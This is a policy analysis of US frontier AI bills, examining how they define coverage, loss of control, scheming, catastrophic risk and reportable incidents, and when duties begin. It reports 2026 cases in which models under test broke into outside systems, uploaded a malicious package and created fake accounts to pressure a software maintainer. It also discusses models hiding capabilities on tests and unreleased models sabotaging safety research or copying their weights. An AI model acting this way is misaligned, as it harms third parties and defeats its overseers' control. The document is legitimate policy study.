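On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update may change the tiers and amounts in H.R. 9925, which date from July.

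## Definitions by capability and by risk

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by computation and money, but its sponsors wrote it because of the dangers frontier models might pose. Several bills describe those dangers directly, in terms such as "loss of control" and "catastrophic risk". In a few bills, this language determines which companies have duties. More often, another test, usually training compute, determines that, and the capability language specifies what regulators should look for in the systems already covered.

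Vague wording does more harm in a coverage test than in a list of dangers to look for, because a company that can't tell whether a bill covers it can't tell whether it is breaking the law. If the list of dangers is vague, testers may waste time on trivial ones, but nobody pays a fine. A House bill of June 25, 2026 uses capability to describe dangers to look for. It would require developers of frontier models to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

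### Capability as a coverage test

The October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capability, namely high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It left the Secretary of Commerce to work out the technical conditions and introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until then.

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo adapted that definition two months later in the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881, which would have directed the FTC to set disclosure rules for foundation models. The 2023 bill required a foundation model to be broadly trained, widely applicable and generally at least a billion parameters in size. The model also had to perform well at tasks that could pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it did. A company had to make disclosures if such a model produced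 more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore have argued that it had nothing to disclose because the chatbot wasn't good at any dangerous task and so wasn't a foundation model.

Beyer introduced a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), on March 26, 2026, with a Republican, Mike Lawler, and a Democrat, Sara Jacobs. This bill, H.R. 8094, takes dangerous performance out of the definition of a foundation model and makes it one of four separate routes to coverage. A company that provides the use of a foundation model has duties if the model meets any one of these tests:

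- It exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, economic security, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, including the company's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

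An engineer can apply the compute test before training starts. The user and download tests require only a count, but it can't be made until after release. The capability test requires experiments, and then someone has to judge whether the performance is "high" and the risk "significant".

Suppose a startup offers a seven-billion-parameter model to 2,000 customers, who use it to write sales letters. The startup is far below all three numerical thresholds. But a model that writes persuasive sales letters can also write persuasive scam letters, and scams are a risk to consumer protection. If that risk is enough to meet the capability test, the test covers nearly every competent chatbot and makes the other three redundant. A court would probably reject that reading for this reason, but the startup would still have to guess how dangerous a model must be to meet the test, and it couldn't find the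 answer in its engineering records.

The sponsors seem to have expected this problem. The FTC must notify a company that the bill covers it at least 14 days before taking any enforcement action. This protects the company from a surprise lawsuit but doesn't rule out penalties for violations before the notice. Small and new businesses also get three months without penalties, starting on the date they become covered. A company that crosses 10 million users can find that date in its own records, but for a company covered by capability, it could be when the model finished training, when someone discovered what it could do, or when the FTC's notice arrived.

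The bill would eventually produce some of the missing evidence. Its disclosure rules would have to cover how a model performs in evaluations, with attention to 12 subjects, including weapons, cybersecurity and health. But only covered companies would have to disclose this, so the information that would best show whether the capability test applies would become available only after someone had decided that it does.

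Two clauses left over from the 2023 version make the test harder to apply. The first allows the FTC to update "the number of monthly output instances" in the first test, but in H.R. 8094 the first test is now the capability test, which contains no number. Under the second clause, which appears in both versions, a model still counts as a foundation model if its provider adds technical safeguards against unsafe uses. This mattered in 2023, when the definition included dangerous performance and a developer might have cited its chatbot's refusals to argue that the model fell outside it. In 2026 the clause remains attached to a definition that no longer mentions danger, while the capability test has no such clause. The phrase "easily modified" probably has the same effect, since someone with a model's weights can often remove its refusals easily, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by moving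 the clause to the capability test.

H.R. 8094 also exempts any "fully open-source model" from its rules but does not define the phrase. A model that could help someone build a weapon might meet the capability test and still be exempt from disclosure because its developer had published everything about it, including the weights.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced in June 2025, avoids most of these difficulties because it places no duties on companies. It would direct the National Security Agency to write a playbook for protecting "covered AI technologies" from theft. The term means advanced AI with critical capabilities that the agency's director determines would pose a grave national security threat if a hostile state or similarly well-funded group acquired it. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed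 human experts in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear matters, offensive hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

The director could apply this test before anyone had evaluated a particular model, because it requires a forecast about a kind of system. An official could decide in 2025 that an AI able to design a new pathogen would be worth stealing, whether or not one existed. If the forecast were wrong, the NSA would have written some unnecessary security advice. The same wording would work badly in a bill that imposes fines, because an official's prediction about a developer's next model could make the developer liable.

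### Superintelligence in S. 2938

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, uses only a compute threshold to determine coverage. Its definitions of dangerous behavior guide the Energy Department's testing program, which would collect data on how likely each covered system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, scheming, the risk that an adversary will weaponize the system, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, and attempts at any of these.

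The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence", and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalization. An AI counts as superintelligent only if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
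- It can enable the device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can enable the device or software to potentially change or improve itself, without outside help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so create grave new dangers for humanity.

A chess program does not meet the second condition, however well it plays. The third condition makes danger part of the definition. A system that outperformed experts in nearly every field but could not change itself would not be superintelligent under this bill. Most writers on the subject use "superintelligent" to describe ability alone and treat control as a separate question.

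The third condition also contains two hedges, "potentially" and "plausibly", so testers might disagree widely about whether an AI agent that can write and run training code already meets it. The program could report both opinions to Congress, but a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders announced in September 2026, would need a firmer definition because a court would have to decide whether a company could keep its product. An executive order of September 29, 2026 further complicated the vocabulary by telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing AI's legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

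### Loss of control and scheming

A "loss-of-control scenario" in S. 2938 is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- It behaves contrary to its instructions or programming by human designers or operators.
- It deviates from rules they established.
- It alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization.
- It operates beyond the scope they intended.
- It pursues goals different from the ones they intended.
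- It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
- It "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

The first branch would cover ordinary software faults. Suppose an airline instructs its customer service chatbot to answer in no more than 100 words, but it sometimes writes 130. Because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its operator's instructions, each overlong answer is a loss-of-control scenario and therefore an adverse AI incident. At a rate of one in every 1,000 replies, a chatbot sending a million replies a day would produce 1,000 such incidents daily. The fourth branch is nearly as broad, since a homework tutor that helps a student write a wedding speech has operated beyond its intended scope.

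The drafters attached a harm condition only to the last branch, and courts often assume that such differences are deliberate. A lawyer could still argue for a narrower reading, because the word "otherwise" in that branch suggests that the first six also concern behavior harmful to humanity. An overlong email about baggage fees would then fall outside the definition.

Under this bill, the main drawback of the broad definition is lost information. If every system has adverse incidents every day, their likelihood is close to 100% for all systems, and the figure doesn't help distinguish a dangerous model from an error-prone one. The Energy Department could fix this without new legislation by recording how serious each incident was. The definition would cause far more trouble in a bill that required companies to report every loss of control within three days.

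"Scheming behavior" is narrower, covering behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. Lying to a customer doesn't count unless the customer is also an operator, and honest errors don't count because the definition requires behavior "to deceive".

A tester may find that last distinction hard to draw. A model might answer 40% of a set of biology questions correctly, then 85% after brief additional training on a few similar questions. It may have been able to answer correctly all along and concealed this, which would be scheming, or the training may have taught it the answer format the test required. The first score would be the same in both cases, so the tester would need other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a pattern of failing only on dangerous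 subjects.

The definition has no exception for tests that provoke deception. If a researcher told a model to keep a secret from its operator, to see how well it can, and the model complied, that would count as scheming. This is reasonable when measuring the behavior in a laboratory, but it would make a count of incidents misleading.

MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed these definitions in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It praises the bill for directing tests toward loss of control, scheming, weapons and infrastructure, which it considers the failures most likely to cause a civilizational catastrophe. That fairly describes the bill's priorities, but the seven branches don't rank those failures, and a program that followed them literally would spend much of its time on bugs.

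### Catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act has a much more exact description of the harm it concerns. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either result must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

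- It provides assistance that isn't publicly available in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and injuries count together, so an incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would qualify, but two separate incidents with 30 victims each would not. The definition of "incident" also matters for fraud. If an AI agent stole an average of $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. Prosecutors could argue that the thefts were a single incident, while the developer could argue that they were 200,000 separate ones.

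The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A library textbook would count as such a source, but a rival company's chatbot would not. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A separate definition of property excludes a fall in the value of shares. If a stock exchange were hacked and lost no data or equipment, a resulting $50 billion fall in share prices would not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

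The FRONTIER Act's list, which covers weapons, crimes and loss of control, also leaves out many fatal accidents. Suppose a power company's engineers follow a frontier model's bad advice, and 60 people die in the resulting blackout. The model provided no weapon, people made the decisions, and nothing evaded anyone's control, so a developer could omit the blackout from its risk plan without breaking the law. S. 3312, which has a category for critical infrastructure, would have been more likely to cover that AI system.

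The second branch also requires courts to consider a hypothetical, because murder, extortion and theft depend partly on a person's state of mind. To decide whether a model's conduct "would constitute" theft, a court has to imagine a human doing the same thing and decide what that human intended. The reference to a cyberattack avoids this problem because it isn't tied to a crime by an individual, but the bill doesn't define a cyberattack.

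The bill covers developers based on compute, revenue and spending, not catastrophic risk, but it requires large frontier developers to plan for that risk. Each must identify thresholds for judging whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", assess every frontier model against them, and use the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. Because each company sets its own thresholds, one might choose a model that helps a biology graduate complete one difficult step of making a pathogen, while another might wait until a model could guide a novice through every step.

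Federal rules would set minimum requirements for these plans, and a licensed assessor would judge whether the largest developers' plans were adequate. The assessor's standard is a comparison of costs and benefits. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an incident that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

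0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

Federal agencies have recently valued a life saved at around $13 million when weighing the cost of safety rules, which would put the expected loss at $1.3 billion. If the model's anticipated benefits were $20 billion, the model would pass easily. The bill's definition permits this calculation, and a developer with a very profitable model has a strong incentive to propose it. But the bill doesn't require it, and an assessor who gave extra weight to disasters could reach the opposite answer.

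### Critical safety incidents

The FRONTIER Act also requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred with one of its own frontier models. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The wording of this definition matters as much as the wording of a coverage test, because a developer that misjudges whether an event qualifies can face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

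The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- there is a loss of control of the model
- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

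California's SB 53 has nearly the same list, but it counts stolen weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. The federal version drops that condition, so a developer would have to report a theft of weights within the 72 hours even if nobody had misused the model.

Without the condition, "loss of control" has no qualifier, and none of the bill's 22 definitions explains it. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, repeats the phrase without explanation. A court could give it the everyday sense of a model that people can no longer direct or stop, or something closer to the seven branches of S. 2938. Under the second reading, the chatbot with the long answers might be reportable.

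### Models that entered outside systems

These definitions were soon tested in the second half of 2026, when models from several companies broke into real outside systems while developers or evaluators were testing the models' hacking skills. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that the best-known case involved Hugging Face, an online repository for AI software.

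Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

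The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During one of its tests, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors plainly had such events in mind. In July, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted a supporter who said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet only one of the bill's four clauses has much chance of applying to such an incident.

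| Clause in the FRONTIER Act | Would it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Probably not | The models entered other organizations' systems, and the duty concerns the developer's own frontier models |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | Nothing in these accounts comes near 50 victims or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Unclear | The models reached systems outside the test, but they were pursuing the tasks people had given them |
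| Deception of the developer | Probably not | Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, and the fake accounts in the British case deceived an outsider |

The fourth clause's exception for evaluations would not determine whether the clause applied, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and these were tests of hacking. If a model had erased its logs to keep Anthropic's staff from noticing an intrusion, the clause could have applied even though the model was under test.

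The outcome then depends on the third clause, which is undefined. A regulator could argue that a company has lost control of a model that is attacking strangers' computers without the company's knowledge. The company could answer that the model never resisted anyone and that staff could have stopped the run at any moment. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made a similar argument at a House hearing on December 2, 2026. According to Johnson, Chilson told members that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

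Under S. 2938, by contrast, the incidents would clearly be loss-of-control scenarios. The models operated beyond the scope their designers intended, which is the fourth branch of the bill's definition, and a model told to stay inside a simulation also broke a rule. The bill requires the developer to take part in the program and hand over materials the Secretary of Energy requests, but not to report such incidents as they happen.

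Existing criminal law may not reach these cases either. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said at the hearing that before writing new laws he wanted to know where current ones, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fall short. Johnson noted that the act requires an intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the cases no human had asked for a break-in. Hawley has suggested amending it to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do.

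The July text of the FRONTIER Act is also weak on near misses. If a model under test gained control of the pumps at a city water plant, but an engineer happened to notice and disconnected it after four minutes, before anyone was hurt, the second clause wouldn't apply, and the developer might deny that it ever lost control. Airlines report near collisions because the next one could be an actual collision. A clause for AI could cover any event that would probably have caused catastrophic harm if someone had not intervened, regardless of why the model acted as it did. The revision that Trahan outlined on November 19 deals with both near misses and deception, but its effect will depend on the exact wording.

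Another option is to regulate the test environment. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought in August 2026 to add language on model containment to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists him among the bill's sponsors. An inspector can check whether a test machine had an internet connection without deciding whether the model went "rogue". A containment rule would also fit Chilson's view that the law should require operators to make such choices with reasonable care. But the rule would apply only to known tests, and a model already in use by customers usually needs its internet connection.

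### Whether capability can be a legal line

A well-chosen definition based on dangerous capabilities goes out of date more slowly than one based on training compute. Burlison asked at the hearing how effective a regulation can be if Congress takes two or three years to write it and the technology has changed by then. A rule for models that can help a novice build a biological weapon would still make sense if training became a hundred times cheaper.

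A problem with capability thresholds is that a model's score also depends on how it is tested. If a law had set the threshold at 80% on ARC-AGI, OpenAI's o3 would have scored below it within the test's cost limit and above it with more computation. A statute would have to specify how much computation, how many attempts and which software tools the tester may use, and developers would soon find better tools.

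Chance also affects the result when a test is short. Suppose the legal threshold is 50% and a model answers 27 of 50 questions correctly, or 54%. The usual margin of error for a test of that size is about 14 percentage points, so the model could easily score below the threshold on a new set of equally hard questions. A longer test would narrow the margin, but experiments on dangerous subjects can require specialists and months of laboratory work.

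A capability threshold also gives a developer whose model is near it a reason not to test thoroughly. The company can stay below the threshold by running a mediocre evaluation and reporting the results honestly, whereas cheating on a compute threshold requires falsifying records. Independent testers reduce this problem if they have full access and enough time.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It describes the blueprint as a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A legislature should therefore have a working test for a capability threshold before writing that threshold into law.

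A capability line is still possible. Drug law depends on safety judgments that nobody can make before a trial, and it works because the statute lets an agency specify the trial and decide what the results mean. An AI law could do the same if it used compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and let an agency specify the tests that follow. New duties would then start when the agency made its decision. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors mandatory rules, also called for testing. Johnson quoted Plummer's proposal that Congress require companies to test "their most powerful models" for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. Congress would still have to define which models that phrase covers, and it couldn't do so by capability until the tests were done.

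### Measuring capability by text prediction

Leading developers have started to discuss a single general measure instead. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

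A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN,

perplexity = 1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(1/N).

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

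As a legal test, a perplexity threshold has some of the convenience of a compute threshold. A computer can calculate perplexity in minutes on a fixed set of documents, even during training, and no biologist has to judge the answers. It is also harder to avoid through efficiency. If a developer finds a way to reach the same quality of prediction with a tenth of the operations, the model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would stay the same and the perplexity threshold would still cover it.

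Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

The gaming objection is easy to illustrate. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each giving the whole text a probability of 2^-400. One divides the document into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their perplexities are

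2^(400/200) = 4.0 and 2^(400/250) = 3.0.

Regulators could correct for this by measuring prediction per character. It would be harder to correct for a developer under a cap wanting its model to look worse at prediction. The developer could make the model less confident, so that the most likely next word got a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8 but still ranked first. The perplexity would rise, but a user who always took the top-ranked word would see no difference.

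Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning matters more for a law because it applies even when no one cheats. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at mathematics when its training rewarded correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached its perplexity limit could stop improving prediction, spend its whole budget on this kind of training, and produce a far more capable agent with the same perplexity.

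## Whether training, internal use or release brings a model under the law

A model can meet a bill's definition before its developer has any duties under the bill. Those duties usually start when the developer does something with the model, such as starting to train it, using it internally or releasing it to outsiders. Two bills with the same compute threshold can therefore start to impose duties for the same model a year apart. If a bill's duties start only at release, a company that never releases its strongest model may never have any duties for that model.

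### Two definitions of "deploy"

Under S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer deploys an advanced AI system when it releases it, sells it or otherwise provides access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes releasing an open-source system. In the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access that a developer gives mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording.

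The exception matters most for outside testers. If a developer lets a university laboratory check whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons, S. 2938 treats that as deployment, as it would a sale to customers, and allows it only while the developer complies with the federal testing program. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same test is not deployment and requires no transparency report.

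An exception based on purpose is also easier to stretch. Suppose a software company gets a model two months before release, uses it to build a product and sends the developer a weekly list of faults. The developer could call this evaluation, but a regulator could answer that the software company mainly wanted to build its product. The developer would have a much weaker case if it opened a "beta test" to 50,000 paying customers.

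S. 2938 is ambiguous in a different way, because "outside the custody of the developer" could describe either the system or the access to it. If it describes the system, the ban on deployment doesn't cover most commercial chatbots, since their weights stay on the developer's servers when people use them on a website. The ban does cover them if the phrase describes the access. A court would probably choose this second reading, since the first would defeat the purpose of the bill, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by writing "to any person outside the developer".

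The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "third party". The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending when it sorts developers into tiers, but its definition of "deploy" doesn't mention affiliates. A laboratory that supplied its model to a sister company with 100,000 employees could therefore argue that the model was still in internal use.

### From the training run to the release

A hypothetical model shows when each bill's duties begin. A laboratory rents a data center in January and starts its first training run above the compute threshold on March 1. By April 30 the run has used 3 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory's engineers begin using the model on May 1, outside testers get access in July, and paying customers get it in September. In December the laboratory publishes the weights. The laboratory has enough revenue and spending to be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, and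 each bill has been law for two years.

| Date | Act | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Rents the data center | May already be a developer, if this is a step toward starting the run | No duty |
| March 1 | Starts training | Must take part in the program and supply materials on request | Becomes a large frontier developer, with 90 days to publish a risk plan |
| May 1 | Uses the model internally | Same duties; no separate rule on internal use | Must decide on internal use under its risk plan, once the plan is due |
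| July | Gives testers access | Deployment | Not deployment |
| September | Sells access | Deployment | Deployment; must publish a transparency report |
| December | Publishes the weights | Deployment | Deployment; may need a new transparency report |

S. 2938 applies earlier, before training begins, because it counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer. Its duty to participate doesn't depend on deployment, so a company that never released anything could still face the daily fine. The bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a laboratory might argue that this excludes a purely internal model. That argument would be weak if engineers in several states used the model to write software for sale.

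Both bills define the covered model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. At a steady pace, the laboratory's run would pass that total around March 21, so on a literal reading no covered model exists before then. But a court would probably look at the laboratory's plans, because both bills are clearly meant to cover a developer when it starts a run. A run that fails after two weeks, at 7 × 10^25 operations, is a harder case because the company set out to train a frontier model but doesn't have one.

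The 90-day period in the FRONTIER Act leaves another gap. The laboratory's plan isn't due until May 30, so its engineers can use the model for most of May before the company has to publish any rules for that use. A developer that already had a plan would not have this gap, because the plan must apply to each of its frontier models.

### What the older bills require before release

S. 2938 would ban deployment by a developer that doesn't participate in the program or doesn't hand over materials. The Energy Department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend containment measures, but the bill doesn't make a good test result a condition of release. It also doesn't require the tests to be finished first, so a company that had enrolled and answered every request for information could apparently release its model right away.

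The bill's duty to participate and its ban would take effect on enactment, but the department would have up to 90 days to set up the program. During that period, a developer would have to take part in a program that might not exist yet. The government would have difficulty collecting a fine for failing to do so, but a cautious company might hold back a release.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the developer's own judgment. A large developer applies its own risk plan when it releases a model or uses one internally, and no official approves the decision. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company can't leave an unreleased model out of its plan.

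The government could issue an emergency order if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer could seek a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Willfully violating the order would be a crime.

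That last provision would change current practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in an August blueprint for federal AI policy that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The FRONTIER Act would give developers in that position a definition to apply and a hearing they could request, neither of which they have now.

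Duties to report incidents also apply before release, because a theft of weights or a loss of control can happen to a model that only employees use. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for these reports fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill.

After release, the main trigger is a "substantial modification", which the FRONTIER Act defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Act's examples are publishing weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and adding a feature. Connecting a chatbot to customers' email fits this definition. Retraining the chatbot to be much better at chemistry fits poorly if the developer offers it through the same website at the same price, because the way it is deployed has not changed. The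 developer would owe a report if the retrained version counted as a new model, but the bill has no rule for deciding that.

The same definition is a problem in the compute test, which adds computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any "other substantial modification" to a model's total. There the phrase must refer to further training. SB 53 uses "material modification" in its compute test, but adopting that term would not solve the problem because the FRONTIER Act already uses it for changes to a developer's risk plan. The drafters need a different term or wording that doesn't rely on a defined term.

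### The SAFE AI Act

Of the late-2026 proposals, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest in regulating what companies do before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

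Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) sponsored the bill. Their November 19 announcement, published by Jacobs's office, refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold for either. According to the announcement, the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

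The sponsors described the trigger differently. Maloy said companies should show they had done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which suggests a check before public release. Testing before internal deployment would happen earlier, possibly by months, and would also cover models that never went into wide use. The outline and the draft may have differed on this, or Maloy may have been describing only the part most people would notice.

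The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, regulate development itself. CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing them, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and train their successors without people.

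Before starting a training run, a company could check whether it would comply with a limit on inputs. If CAISI allowed each new model no more than four times the computation used for the company's previous one, a company whose last run took 2 × 10^26 operations could use up to 8 × 10^26 for the next. A limit on growth in capabilities would be harder to apply, because the company might not know how capable the new model was until training had finished, and any general measure, such as perplexity, would miss some abilities.

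Hashim and colleagues reported that the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but that most of the draft's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. They called this delay the draft's biggest problem. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, the tests before internal use would not have started until June 2028.

The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, this liability could apply even to a model that had never been deployed. If such a model broke into another company's servers during testing, that company could sue the developer.

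### The MONITOR Act

Release is the main trigger for regulation under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime for "advanced AI models" that would require a company to get approval before releasing one. They say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent verification organizations to test models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the government test them directly.

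"Advanced AI models" is too vague to work as a coverage test without a number or an official list. Schiff's December 3 announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's subject only as development of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI. The coverage definition matters more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because a company that wrongly concludes it isn't covered has put an unlicensed product on the market rather than just failed to give the government a document.

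Licensing also changes what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the SAFE AI Act as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary has to act to block a release. Under MONITOR, a company without approval has to wait, so a backlog would delay both safe and dangerous models. A deadline would limit the delay but weaken the check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has such a deadline, so a company could release its model if CAISI didn't finish testing in time. The testing requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet the deadline.

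Schiff's interest extended beyond release. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised a proposal to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require this of all companies. A monitor inside a company could see how employees used an unreleased model. But if only release needs approval, the regulator could not respond to a monitor's report of dangerous internal use by refusing a license.

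| Bill | Before release | Internal use | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Developer must take part in testing program | Covered by the program, with no separate rule | Ban on deployment by a developer that doesn't comply |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Transparency report; larger developers also apply their own risk plans | Larger developers apply their plans and report risks | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |
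| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests and federal safety standards | Government tests before use | Secretary can block release or issue an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Approval rule concerns release | Refusal of approval |

### The Schatz–Warner–Kim bill

Democratic Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey made another proposal in late 2026. It is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues counted as serious frontier bills on December 4. Two months earlier, Schatz had argued in an interview that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

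A senator who wants people to stay in control of AI could support a licensing rule for public releases, a limit on automated research inside laboratories, or both. That goal therefore doesn't determine a coverage test. A bill's reach depends on which models it covers and whether training, internal use or release triggers its duties.

### The case for covering internal use

Supporters of rules on internal use argue that the most serious risks now come from models the public has never seen. A company can give an unreleased model access to its source code, its data centers and the systems that train the next model. If the model pursued a goal its developers didn't intend, it could sabotage safety research or copy its weights to another computer. A law that applied only after release would not cover the period when this could first happen.

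The intrusions of 2026 support part of this argument, since they happened during tests rather than customer use. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for more examination of models before companies deployed them, "both internally and externally".

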